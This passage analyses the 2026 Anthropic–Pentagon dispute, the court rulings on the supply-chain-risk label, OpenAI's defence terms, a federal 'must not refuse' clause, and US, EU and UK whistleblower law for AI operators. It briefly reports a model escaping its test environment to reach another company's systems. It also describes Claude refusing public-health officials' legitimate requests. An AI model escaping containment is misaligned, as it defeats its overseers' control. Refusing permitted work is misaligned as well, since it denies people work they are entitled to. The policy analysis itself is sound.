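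An any-lawful-use term removes most of these limits by letting the government use the AI system for any lawful purpose, even one the supplier's usage policy forbids. It doesn't permit unlawful uses, so a supplier could still object to an attack on marked ambulances. The term matters when a use is legal but the supplier thinks it is dangerous or beyond what its product can do.

### The two uses Anthropic would not allow

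Claude was already in wide military use when the dispute began. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California records that US intelligence and defence agencies had used it since 2024, and that the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025. The usage policy for this work was looser than for ordinary customers. It allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

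In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on the department's GenAI.mil platform. The department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, instructed the department to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

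Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave mostly practical reasons for refusing. He wrote to the department that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. Anthropic also argued that AI had made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a use could be lawful only because Congress had not yet considered it. Amodei offered several times to help the department move to another supplier.

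At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 pm on 27 February to accept. If it did not, the department would either designate it a "supply chain risk" or compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions under the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private production for national defence. These threats conflict, since designating Anthropic a risk implies that Claude is too dangerous to use, while compelling the company to supply it implies that the department needs it.

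Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for departments that depended on it. Hegseth then accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions" of the military, and announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. Anthropic received a letter with the formal designation on 4 March. The same day, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, sent new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

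Other agencies had already acted. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, issued Anthropic stop-work orders, an ordinary contract tool, and told its teams to pause work using the company's models. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, points out that the Pentagon could have wound down its whole relationship with Anthropic through ordinary procurement channels, but chose a rarely used security law.

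### Two statutes, two courts

The Pentagon in fact relied on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. It filed both cases on 9 March.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct creates the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage, maliciously add unwanted functions or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
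| What the government can do | Exclude a supplier from the defence department's national security systems | Exclude a supplier from an agency's contracts, and from subcontracts for that agency's work |
| Which court hears a challenge | A federal district court, here in California | Only the federal appeals court in Washington |
| Result for Anthropic | Won on 27 August 2026 | Lost on 25 September 2026 |

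Both laws require the government to find that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. Neither allowed Hegseth to forbid defence contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic.

### Judge Lin's ruling for Anthropic

Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, granted a preliminary injunction on 26 March. The government appealed a week later, according to a court brief by Anthropic (2026). In her final judgment on 27 August, Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, denied it a fair process and violated section 3252. She rejected only the company's claim that the president had exceeded his authority and its claims against some agencies that had done little or nothing.

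Much of the judgment concerns how much control Anthropic had over models the military was using. In a four-page memorandum, the government's main justification, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a war. But the government did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the department has deployed it. A deployed model stays the same until someone replaces it, and the department tests each replacement before approving it. Anthropic also can't see what military users type into Claude. It therefore had no technical means of enforcing its contractual ban on the two uses.

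Lin also doubted that the government feared sabotage. Officials had threatened to declare Claude essential, had kept negotiating after the designation and were still discussing work with Anthropic on Mythos, a newer model. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, officials wanted to make an example of a company that had criticised them. Lin accepted, as did Anthropic, that the department could choose any AI supplier it liked, but not that it could punish the one it rejected.

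### The D.C. Circuit's ruling for the Pentagon

The appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, was less sympathetic from the start, and on 8 April it refused to suspend the other designation while the case continued. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing military technology during a war, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

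At the hearing in May, the judges seemed as worried about AI itself as about Anthropic. Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", and Judge Gregory Katsas said it might not work in the ways the government wanted (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). This reasonable worry applies to every large AI model, including whichever one replaces Claude. The government had conceded this in California.

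In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), D.C. Circuit judges Katsas and Rao ruled for the department on 25 September. The majority based the decision on the restrictions that Anthropic trains into its models, which had stopped Claude more than once from doing what government users asked. It also cited a recent disagreement over whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in a military operation abroad, which left the department unsure that Claude would work when needed.

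Judge Lin had interpreted the same events differently. The refusals in the record before her involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a public health agency using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The operation was the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. An Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's role in it, but Amodei told the department before the designation that the company had no objection.

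The majority had a better answer to the point about access. Anthropic may be unable to access a deployed model, but it decides how each new version behaves, and the military can't keep using an old version forever. In the court's words, the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber" (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026)). Testing each version would reduce the risk from new restrictions, though a test may miss one that appears only in unusual circumstances.

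The majority held that setting such restrictions counts as "manipulating" a product, even when the supplier does so openly and for good reasons. It took "manipulate" to mean arranging or controlling something skilfully and "deny" to mean declining to allow something, and concluded that the statute "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". It rejected the free speech claim because it thought the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its views on regulating AI.

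Judge Karen Henderson dissented. In her view, "manipulate" means deliberate subversion by deceptive means because it appears alongside words like "sabotage" and "maliciously". She wrote that Congress had not aimed the law at a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. She also warned that the next supplier would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) quotes her objection that the majority's reading covers any contractor willing and able to enforce restrictions that the department finds unreasonable. CCIA, a technology trade association, had supported Anthropic in the case.

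The wording of the two statutes gives the majority some support, since Congress wrote "adversary" in the older law and "any person" in the newer one, and presumably meant something by the change. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. But "any person" settles only who can create a risk, not whether an open contract term is the kind of conduct Congress had in mind. Henderson's reading is more natural on that question. Almost every software company arranges how its product works and declines to allow some uses. Under the majority's definition, those companies' main protection is the requirement to consider less intrusive measures, and the court applied it leniently. It accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" instead of examining each use of Claude. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly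 criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words point to a different kind of threat.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The court had not announced a decision by 20 November. That day, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted that it would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the designation under section 4713 stands, and the Pentagon can bar Claude from its own systems and from its contractors' work for it.

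### Whether a supplier should have a say

The Pentagon's best argument is that elected officials, rather than companies, should decide how a country fights. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can cut off money for a weapon, but neither can remove the head of an AI company. *Anthropic's Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law*, an article in Tech Policy Press, calls a supplier's use restrictions "reverse regulation" because a private company is setting rules for the government. The article accepts that such restrictions are legal and common but objects to companies settling basic questions about privacy and national security.

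According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. An officer with 90 seconds to authorise a strike can't wait for the company to answer. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that a supplier of critical AI creates this kind of uncertainty when it keeps control over lawful military uses. Thayer, who filed a brief supporting the government, agrees that a company may criticise the government and decline its business.

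Anthropic's best argument is that it knows its product. It had trained and tested Claude, and it thought the model would make mistakes in choosing targets by itself. A supplier can state such limits without directing military operations, as an aircraft manufacturer does when it specifies a maximum speed. The argument is strong for lethal autonomous warfare, where the company was describing a technical weakness that might disappear in a later model. It is weaker for mass surveillance, where the company objected largely because the law had not kept up. Many people would share that objection, but it is a political judgement that Anthropic's engineers have no special authority to make.

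The Pentagon's argument that elected officials should decide how the military uses its tools supports buying a different model more than it supports punishing Anthropic. Those officials can choose tools that come without conditions, and Hegseth told the company he had "many other vendors to choose from". Voters don't lose control when a company says what it won't sell, but they might if every capable supplier insisted on the same limits, or if the military already depended on one model too heavily to stop using it. The second condition was partly met in 2026, which is presumably why the government wanted six months to remove Claude.

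The timing of a refusal seems to matter more than whether a company may refuse at all. The military can plan around a limit that both sides know about before they sign, but even a good limit is much harder to defend when the supplier interprets it during an operation.

### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon as the talks with Anthropic collapsed, and published parts of it on 28 February 2026. The agreement allowed the department to use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, but barred the models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. After criticism from employees and others, OpenAI announced an added term against intentional surveillance of Americans, including deliberate tracking with personal data that the government has bought.

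OpenAI's limit on weapons is weaker than the one Anthropic had asked for. The department's policy on autonomous weapons calls for appropriate human judgement over the use of force but doesn't ban such weapons, so OpenAI's limit applies only where the department has already restricted itself. OpenAI replied to critics that the contract refers to the laws and policies in force when it was signed, so the department could not loosen the contract by changing its rules later.

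OpenAI relied more on controlling how the models run. It said it would provide them only through the cloud, keep control of its own safety software, and involve engineers and safety researchers who hold security clearances. Anthropic had no comparable control once Claude was on military systems. The version for national security users recorded risk scores for prompts, but Anthropic couldn't see the scores and the safeguard couldn't block anything. OpenAI's weaker promise may therefore be easier to enforce. In an internal memo that the press obtained, however, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater".

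OpenAI's approach is also in tension with the D.C. Circuit's ruling, because a company that runs its own filters on a live military system has more power to "deny" a function than one that hands over a fixed model. The Pentagon accepted this arrangement from OpenAI, which suggests that it objected more to Anthropic's contract terms, or to Anthropic itself, than to suppliers having technical control.

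The cleared staff could matter most to human oversight, since they may see how the military uses the system while there is still time to object. But OpenAI's published terms gave them no stated power to halt an operation. They could presumably warn the company, which said it could end the contract if the government broke it. Secrecy rules might stop them from explaining the problem to colleagues without a clearance, including the executives who would decide whether to end the contract. As a contractor's employees, they also have the same weak protection if they refuse.

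### "Must not refuse"

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates standing contracts through which other federal agencies buy commercial products, including software. In March 2026 it proposed a clause for AI that would have given the government a licence to use AI systems for any lawful government purpose. Under the draft, a system also "must not refuse" to produce outputs or analyses because of its supplier's discretionary policies.

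The GSA's draft goes further than an ordinary any-lawful-use term. Anthropic could in principle have accepted an ordinary term and still sold a model trained to decline certain requests, but under the draft those refusals could themselves be a breach. The clause is meant to solve a real problem for agencies, as the refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention show. Officials who track disease may well have to ask about dangerous organisms, and a general-purpose model can't easily distinguish these officials from someone planning an attack.

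It is hard to tell which refusals come from a "discretionary policy". Suppose a benefits agency asks a model to name the claimants most likely to commit fraud, using only their postcodes and surnames, and the model replies that this would be unreliable and unfair. The supplier could call that an accurate statement about the data, while the agency could call it the supplier's politics. Training produces factual warnings and policy refusals together, so the supplier may not be able to remove one and keep the other. A model trained hard never to refuse might also stop telling officials when their question has no good answer.

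The GSA's June revision of the draft includes duties that flow down from the contract holder to several kinds of supplier. This matters because the contract holder often did not build the model, and only the developer can change how it behaves. A reseller, for example, can promise that a system will not refuse but cannot change the system to keep that promise.

### What a supplier's refusal does for an operator

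A restriction in the model itself can protect an operator more completely than any of the laws on refusal. If the labelling tool would not rank a vehicle marked as an ambulance, none of the three analysts, whatever their employment status, would ever have to confirm the label or need a lawyer. But the restriction would also apply when an ambulance had lost its legal protection, as can happen, for instance, when fighters use it to attack. An analyst who saw this happening might be unable to make the tool record it.

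A restriction in the contract does much less to protect operators who refuse an order. Suppose the officer tells the analysts to let the tool select and attack targets by itself, and the supplier's usage policy forbids this. The sergeant could still commit a crime by refusing on that ground alone, because breaching a company's policy doesn't make a military order unlawful. The civil servant may refuse an order to violate "a law, rule, or regulation", but a software licence is probably none of these. The contractor's employee is in a slightly better position if their own company agreed to the policy, because the company then has its own reason to object. All three would first have to know the policy's terms, and operators seldom see the contracts for their tools.

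If the supplier withdraws altogether, the operators remain in their posts, and an officer could still give them the same order. After the March designation, the Pentagon's chief information officer told the department to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, and other companies were ready to replace them. An analyst who had learned where one model tends to go wrong would have to learn this again for another, probably while working through the same target list.

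A supplier's reasons for refusing may be more useful to operators than the refusal itself. Amodei told the Pentagon in detail how Claude behaves, including its "edge cases, and failure modes". A sergeant on the night shift who received that explanation would have specific grounds to ask for a second check on a target, and would find it harder to claim afterwards that nobody could have known the tool might be wrong.

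## Who is protected when reporting flaws in AI systems

US law generally protects operators better when they report a flaw than when they refuse an order, because they usually need only a reasonable belief that what they report is true, even if they turn out to be wrong. The report must also concern particular kinds of wrongdoing or danger and go to particular people. Lawyers call a report that meets these conditions a protected disclosure.

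The conditions depend on employment status, so three analysts who make the same complaint about the same tool may not get the same protection.

### The main US statutes

| | Service members | Civil servants | Contractors' staff | Intelligence staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. 1034 | 5 U.S.C. 2302(b)(8) | 10 U.S.C. 4701 (defence and NASA); 41 U.S.C. 4712 (most other agencies) | 50 U.S.C. 3234 |
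| Who is covered | Members of the armed forces | Most employees and applicants, but not in intelligence agencies or policy-making posts | Employees of contractors, subcontractors and grantees, but not for intelligence work | Employees of intelligence agencies and of their contractors |
| What they may report | Broken laws or regulations, gross mismanagement, gross waste, abuse of authority, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | The same | The same, but everything except the danger must relate to a federal contract, grant or funds | Much the same |
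| To whom | The chain of command, an inspector general, Congress and some others | Almost anyone, unless the information is classified or a statute bars its release | A fixed list of officials, courts and company managers | Supervisors, agency heads, inspectors general and the congressional intelligence committees |
| Burden of proof | The inspector general must find reprisal more likely than not | The report contributed to the punishment; the agency must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted anyway | The same as for civil servants | Set by presidential procedures modelled on the civil service rules |
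| Remedy | The service can correct records and restore rank or pay; no lawsuit for damages | The Merit Systems Protection Board can order reinstatement, back pay and damages | The agency can order reinstatement, damages and costs; if it refuses or takes too long, a jury trial | The agency head can order a remedy; no trial |

The lists of what people may report are nearly identical, so most of the differences are in who can receive the report and what happens if the employer retaliates.

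Service members have some protection that the others lack. A commander who punishes someone in retaliation for a protected communication commits a crime under military law (U.S. Code's *Title 10, Armed Forces*). But service members can't sue their service for damages. They complain to an inspector general, normally within a year, and the secretary of their service decides what to do about the findings. In September 2025 Hegseth also told senior officers that he was ending anonymous complaints, which may deter people who fear their commander will learn who complained.

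Civil servants have the widest choice of whom to report to. The U.S. Code protects them even if they report orally, off duty, from a bad motive, or to a supervisor who is involved in the wrongdoing. They may go to a newspaper if the information is unclassified and no statute specifically prohibits its release, which is why the air marshal in *MacLean* won his case. To decide whether an employee's belief was reasonable, a tribunal asks what a "disinterested observer" could conclude from the facts the employee knew or could easily have found out. An analyst who could have checked the video in ten seconds and didn't might therefore have trouble defending a mistaken report.

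Civil servants whose main job is to regularly investigate and disclose wrongdoing must meet an extra requirement. If they make a report in the normal course of that work, they have to show that the agency acted in reprisal for it. This rule could apply to an official who audits an agency's AI systems for unlawful discrimination, but it would not apply to a colleague who found the same problem by accident.

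The administration has also considered making many more civil servants sign non-disclosure agreements. *Bill would let federal whistleblowers sue if disciplined over violating NDAs* (Wagner, 2026) describes a proposal by Virginia Democrats in response. The law already requires these agreements to state that they don't override whistleblower rights, and it forbids any agreement that stops employees from reporting wrongdoing to Congress or an inspector general. But an employee who reads only the threatening parts may still keep quiet.

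### Telling the right person

In the ambulance case, all three analysts tell the officer in charge of the shift that the tool is ranking marked ambulances as targets. The content of each warning probably qualifies for protection, because a reasonable person could see it as evidence of a coming unlawful attack. The sergeant's warning is a protected communication because the officer is in the sergeant's chain of command. The civilian's warning also counts, since the officer is the civilian's supervisor and a warning to a supervisor can be spoken.

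The contractor's employee may have told the wrong person. U.S. Code's *Contractor employees*, the section that covers defence contractors, limits protected disclosures to these recipients:

- a member of Congress or a representative of a congressional committee
- an inspector general
- the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress
- a defence department or NASA employee responsible for overseeing or managing the contract
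- the Justice Department or another law enforcement agency
- a court or grand jury
- a company manager or other employee whose responsibilities include investigating, discovering or addressing misconduct.

An officer who runs a shift doesn't necessarily oversee the contract, and a company night supervisor who only arranges the rota might not qualify either. The safest course is to send the same warning to the contracting officer's staff and the company's compliance office, preferably in writing. The analyst would have to know this in advance, because neither office is likely to be open at night. The law requires companies to tell employees about their rights in writing, but employees can easily forget a notice posted in the break room.

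The U.S. Code's *Enhancement of Contractor Protection From Reprisal for Disclosure of Certain Information* sets almost the same conditions for contractors at civilian agencies. Under both statutes, an employee has three years to complain to the agency's inspector general about retaliation. The inspector general has 180 days to report, and can take up to 180 more if the employee agrees. The head of the agency then has 30 days to grant or deny relief. An employee who is denied relief, or who has waited 210 days without an order (longer if they agreed to an extension), can sue the company in federal court and ask for a jury.

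Contractors' employees are in one respect better protected than civil servants, because they can eventually take their case to a jury with no connection to the agency. Civil servants generally have to rely on the Merit Systems Protection Board, which has a long queue and weakened independence. An employment contract can't take away the rights of a contractor's employee, although courts have disagreed about whether a clause requiring private arbitration takes away a "right" or only changes where the employee can enforce it.

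Self-employed operators are less clearly protected. Both statutes refer to "an employee of a contractor" and to personal services contractors, wording that fits someone on a company's payroll much better than a freelancer. A freelance analyst who does the same work as an employee may have no protection if the company ends the contract.

Congress has come close to fixing some of this with the bill described earlier, the *Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act of 2026*, which would also protect contractors' staff who refuse unlawful orders. The bill has gone through several versions, of which the Senate passed one on 21 May and the House passed its own on 20 July. The House text, printed in the Congressional Record, covers contractors and subcontractors as well as their current and former employees, so a freelance analyst who holds a contract or subcontract should qualify.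 It also rules out arbitration agreements signed before a dispute.

The two chambers then had to agree on one text. The House version leaves out intelligence contractors, according to FedManager's *Congress Approves Expanded Whistleblower Protections for Federal Contractors*. The House scheduled an amended form of the Senate bill for 30 November (Newsroom America's *House Returns Week of November 30 With Whistleblower, Transplant and Affordability Bills* (2026)). It postponed the bill that day after an objection that too few members were present, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Two New Senators, a Permitting Rule, and a Whistleblower Bill* (2026).

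Ten days earlier President Trump had signed an executive order about contractors' dealings with Congress. It directs agencies to consider ending a company's contracts if the company doesn't notify the White House of requests from Congress or doesn't follow White House instructions on what to withhold (Will (2026), in *Government contractors must alert White House of congressional requests, order says*). An executive order can't repeal a statute, so an analyst who writes to a senator on their own initiative should keep their protection. But a company that could lose all its government work over one unapproved answer has a strong reason to discourage its staff from talking to Congress, and it may not tell them that they should still be protected if they write on their own initiative.

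### Intelligence and classified work

Military AI often depends on intelligence agencies. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, for example, has run much of the image analysis behind Maven since 2023. The contractor statutes don't apply to these agencies, and they don't protect a contractor's employee whose report relates to an intelligence agency's activities or who found the problem while working for one. A contractor's analyst could therefore lose the right to a jury trial because they found the flaw while working for an intelligence agency rather than another agency.

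A separate law, 50 U.S.C. 3234, bars retaliation against employees of intelligence agencies and, since 2018, their contractors' staff. It protects mostly internal reports, made to supervisors, the head of the agency, inspectors general, the Director of National Intelligence and the congressional intelligence committees. The agency's inspector general normally investigates a complaint of retaliation, and a dissatisfied employee can ask the inspector general for the whole intelligence community for an outside review. The reviewers can only recommend a remedy to the head of the agency.

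These disputes are kept out of court because a public trial could reveal how the government collects intelligence. But this means an agency embarrassed by the report makes the final decision on whether it retaliated. Losing a security clearance is also a more serious threat than dismissal, because an analyst without one can't do similar work for any employer. Federal law prohibits agencies from revoking a clearance in retaliation, but employees have to pursue that complaint through the executive branch too.

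Classification also limits what people outside the intelligence agencies can disclose. An ordinary civil servant can take a classified problem to an inspector general or the Special Counsel, but can take it to Congress only if a non-intelligence agency classified it and it doesn't reveal intelligence sources or methods. The statute for civilian agencies' contractors gives nobody a new right to disclose classified information. An analyst could probably describe a flaw without revealing secrets, for example by saying that a labelling tool confuses ambulances with military lorries in low light. But whoever receives the report may need to watch the classified video to check it, which requires a clearance.

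### When a dangerous error breaks no rule

Whistleblower laws are designed mainly for people who discover wrongdoing. When an AI system has a flaw, often nobody has done anything wrong. The system can make mistakes that kill people even after the developer has tested it and the agency has approved it.

Suppose the labelling tool processes 2,000 vehicles a night and wrongly marks one in a thousand as military. An analyst notices the pattern after a month. No law requires the tool to be right more than 99.9% of the time, so there may be no violation to report. Choosing the tool was not gross mismanagement, which is much worse than a debatable decision, and the tool isn't a gross waste of money if it saves a lot of labour. If a general decided that this error rate was acceptable, the analyst's objection may look like a disagreement over policy. The civil service statute protects such an objection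 only if the employee reasonably believes it reveals one of the listed problems.

A report of "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety" can be protected even if nobody broke a rule. The leading case concerns Teresa Chambers, the chief of the US Park Police, whom the government fired after she told The Washington Post in 2003 that a shortage of officers was making parks and a busy road less safe. The appeals court that hears these cases considered how likely the harm was, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be. The Merit Systems Protection Board ordered her reinstatement in 2011.

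The analyst's report would do fairly well on these factors if it stated that one error per thousand vehicles means two false military labels a night, some of which could lead to an attack within hours. A report that said only "the tool makes mistakes" would be too vague to show a *specific* danger. Operators would therefore be much better protected if they could see the system's error logs, because they could then report numbers instead of impressions.

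Two difficulties remain. The officers who choose targets may catch most of the errors, which would make the harm less likely, and the analyst may not know how many they catch. It is also uncertain whether the "public" whose safety the statutes refer to includes civilians in a foreign war zone. The wording doesn't exclude them, but the familiar cases are about American parks, hospitals and workplaces.

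Financial harm from an AI system may be even harder to report. If a benefits algorithm wrongly rejects 3% of claims, people may lose their rent money, but that isn't obviously a danger to health or safety, so the official has to argue that the errors violate the benefits law. Colleen Taylor could see that individual Robodebt notices were wrong. Under the American rules, that would probably have been enough to protect her report, because she would have needed only reasonable evidence of a violation.

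If the contract requires the tool to reach a certain accuracy, contractors' staff who know of the requirement may also be able to report a shortfall as a breach connected with the contract, and concealment of the shortfall as fraud.

### California's catastrophe threshold

People who develop AI models have had a similar problem. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. He and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind then published a letter complaining that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help them, because the risks they feared were not yet illegal. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) uses his story to argue for a whistleblower law written for AI.

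California passed such a law, SB 53, in September 2025. It protects employees of companies that train the largest AI models when they reasonably believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated the act. Employees can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. The burden of proof resembles the federal one, and an employee who wins can obtain a court order and legal fees.

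The phrase about danger is almost the same as the federal one, but the threshold for harm is much higher. A catastrophic risk has to involve the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or evading its developer's control. The ambulance tool could cause three deaths a week for years without meeting that definition, because no single incident would be large enough.

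SB 53 also protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who comes across a dangerous behaviour while working on something else isn't covered, and neither is someone who uses the model at another company or in the military. Even a very large disaster in war might not count, because the act excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activity. California's general whistleblower law protects a much wider range of employees, but only when they report legal violations, and a dangerous flaw may not be one.

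Legislators had a reasonable case for a high threshold. They wanted to deal with disasters that no existing regulator was watching for, without turning every bug report into a potential lawsuit. But they set the threshold for reporting flaws, and an employee's false alarm to the attorney general does far less damage than one that shuts down a model. People also seldom know, when they first notice a flaw, whether it could injure five people or 500.

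### Federal bills on AI whistleblowers

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, uses the lower federal standard. It would protect current and former employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if no one has broken the law. Remedies would include reinstatement, back pay and damages (Capitol Releases).

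Sayidali and colleagues illustrate the difference with an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment in 2026 and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It is unclear whether current law would have protected an employee who foresaw this and warned the government. Grassley's bill would not have required the employee to name a law that the escape would break.

In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress passes almost every year. It would cover contractors as well as employees. That could matter a good deal to operators, because AI companies and their customers both use outside staff to test and run systems. The amendment was still a proposal in August, when Sayidali and colleagues called it the protections' best chance of reaching a vote.

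The Great American AI Act is a much broader proposal that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released as a draft for comment on 4 June 2026 (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026)). It combines protections for employees of AI developers with safety reporting and a three-year limit on some state AI laws, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The act could give AI workers a federal protection while weakening a state one, depending on how Congress wrote that limit. Obernolte and Trahan have since introduced the part of the draft on independent audits and transparency reports as a bill (Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*).

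| | What the danger must be | Who could report it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident | Developers' employees who work on safety risks | In force since January 2026 |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Substantial and specific | Current and former AI employees | Introduced in May 2025 |
| Grassley and Coons's defence-bill amendment | Substantial and specific | The same, plus contractors | Proposed in June 2026 |
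| Great American AI Act | Not settled | Employees of AI developers | Draft from June 2026; the audit and transparency part is now a separate bill |

None of these would do much for the sergeant, whose protection comes from military law. They could help the contractor's employee, and they could be even more helpful to the engineers who built the labelling tool, since those engineers may know about an error long before an analyst sees it.

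### The European approach

Protection under the EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive depends much less on employment status. The directive covers employees, civil servants, the self-employed, volunteers, trainees and anyone who works under the supervision of a contractor, subcontractor or supplier. Former workers and job applicants can also qualify. A freelance analyst, a subcontractor's employee and a civil servant at the same benefits office would have the same basic protection, as long as they learned of the problem through their work.

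The directive also makes retaliation easier to prove. The worker has to show that they made a report and then suffered harm, such as dismissal or the early end of a contract. The law then presumes the harm was retaliation unless the employer proves it had proper grounds. In the US, the worker must first produce evidence that the report contributed to the employer's decision.

Workers can report inside their organisation or go directly to a public authority. They can go to the press if the authority fails to act in time, or if they have good reason to think the public is in imminent danger. This gives them less choice of whom to tell than US civil servants have for unclassified information, but far more than US contractors' staff have.

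The directive protects only reports of breaches of EU law in certain fields, so a dangerous but lawful error may fall outside it. The EU's AI Act partly solves this problem by making more errors unlawful and, from August 2026, applying the directive to reports of infringements of the act. The act requires "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, policing and welfare, to be suitably accurate and robust. Once that requirement applies, an official who reports that a benefits system makes too many mistakes could be reporting a breach. In November 2025, however, the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules beyond their original start date of August 2026, which would delay the point at which such mistakes could breach them.

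None of this would apply to the ambulance tool. The AI Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and the directive leaves national security to the member states. A German soldier who reports a faulty targeting system has to rely on national law.

British law deals more directly with errors that are lawful but dangerous. Since 1998 it has protected workers who reasonably believe that a report is in the public interest and shows that even a single person's health or safety is in danger, or is likely to be. The danger need not be substantial, specific or illegal. The law covers agency workers and many others whom one organisation supplies to another, and a tribunal can award unlimited compensation. But it excludes the armed forces and the intelligence services, so a British contractor's analyst could have more protection than a sergeant working alongside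 them.

### The SAIC engineer's lawsuit

Deborah Hale, a software safety engineer with about 40 years' experience, alleges in a lawsuit that SAIC pushed her out in 2023 for reporting errors in the code of the Multiple Launch Rocket System. SAIC is the contractor that also employed the lead video analyst in the Uruzgan case. The software helps calculate the rockets' trajectories from targeting information that soldiers type in. No court had ruled on her allegations when The Independent reported them in *Military contractor says she was fired for noting problem*, and SAIC said it could not comment on litigation. Nobody has described the software as AI, and Hale reviewed its code rather than operating it.

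According to the complaint, SAIC promoted Hale on 1 April 2023 to a job that required her to review the code line by line. She soon found several serious problems and told her bosses, who did nothing. A week later she told another manager, who brought in two more senior ones. A few days later, her supervisor said she was coming off the project. She raised the errors again at a staff meeting on 13 April, where a senior safety engineer backed her up. The next day the company put her on unpaid leave and gave her until 12 May to find another position at SAIC. She says her complaints kept her from finding one, and that the company has since made it hard for her to find work elsewhere.

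If these dates are right, her last day of paid work came two weeks after her promotion. That timing would help her under the federal contractor statutes, but the company could still win by proving, for example, that it moved her because of a genuine dispute over her performance.

Her complaint lists at least eight sets of rules that the code allegedly violated, from an Army software safety policy to NATO and NASA documents. This approach makes sense when the law favors reports of violations. Hale could take it because rocket software has had detailed safety standards for decades, and she knew them. An analyst who finds that a new AI model misreads a shadow may have no comparable rule to cite.

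She also reported everything to people inside the company. Dan Grazier, a former Marine officer at the Stimson Center, a think tank, told The Independent that he had several times seen people use the proper channels and lose their jobs. If she had also gone to an inspector general, she would have had an independent record and a clearly protected disclosure. Most employees are reluctant to do that in the first week because they expect the company to fix the problem.

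### How often complaints succeed

Inspectors general uphold a small share of the reprisal complaints they receive. The Pentagon's inspector general upholds a handful of complaints from contractors' staff in a typical year. The office closes most of them without a full investigation, often because the complaint doesn't describe a protected disclosure or a punishment that the statute covers.

It is hard to know how much of the low success rate reflects weak complaints. People who lose their jobs sometimes sincerely but wrongly connect it with something they reported. But failed complaints also include those from employees who were fired for reporting a real danger but had told the wrong manager. The low success rate therefore doesn't show that retaliation is rare, though it does indicate what an employee can expect. An employee can also get something from a settlement without any finding against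 the company.

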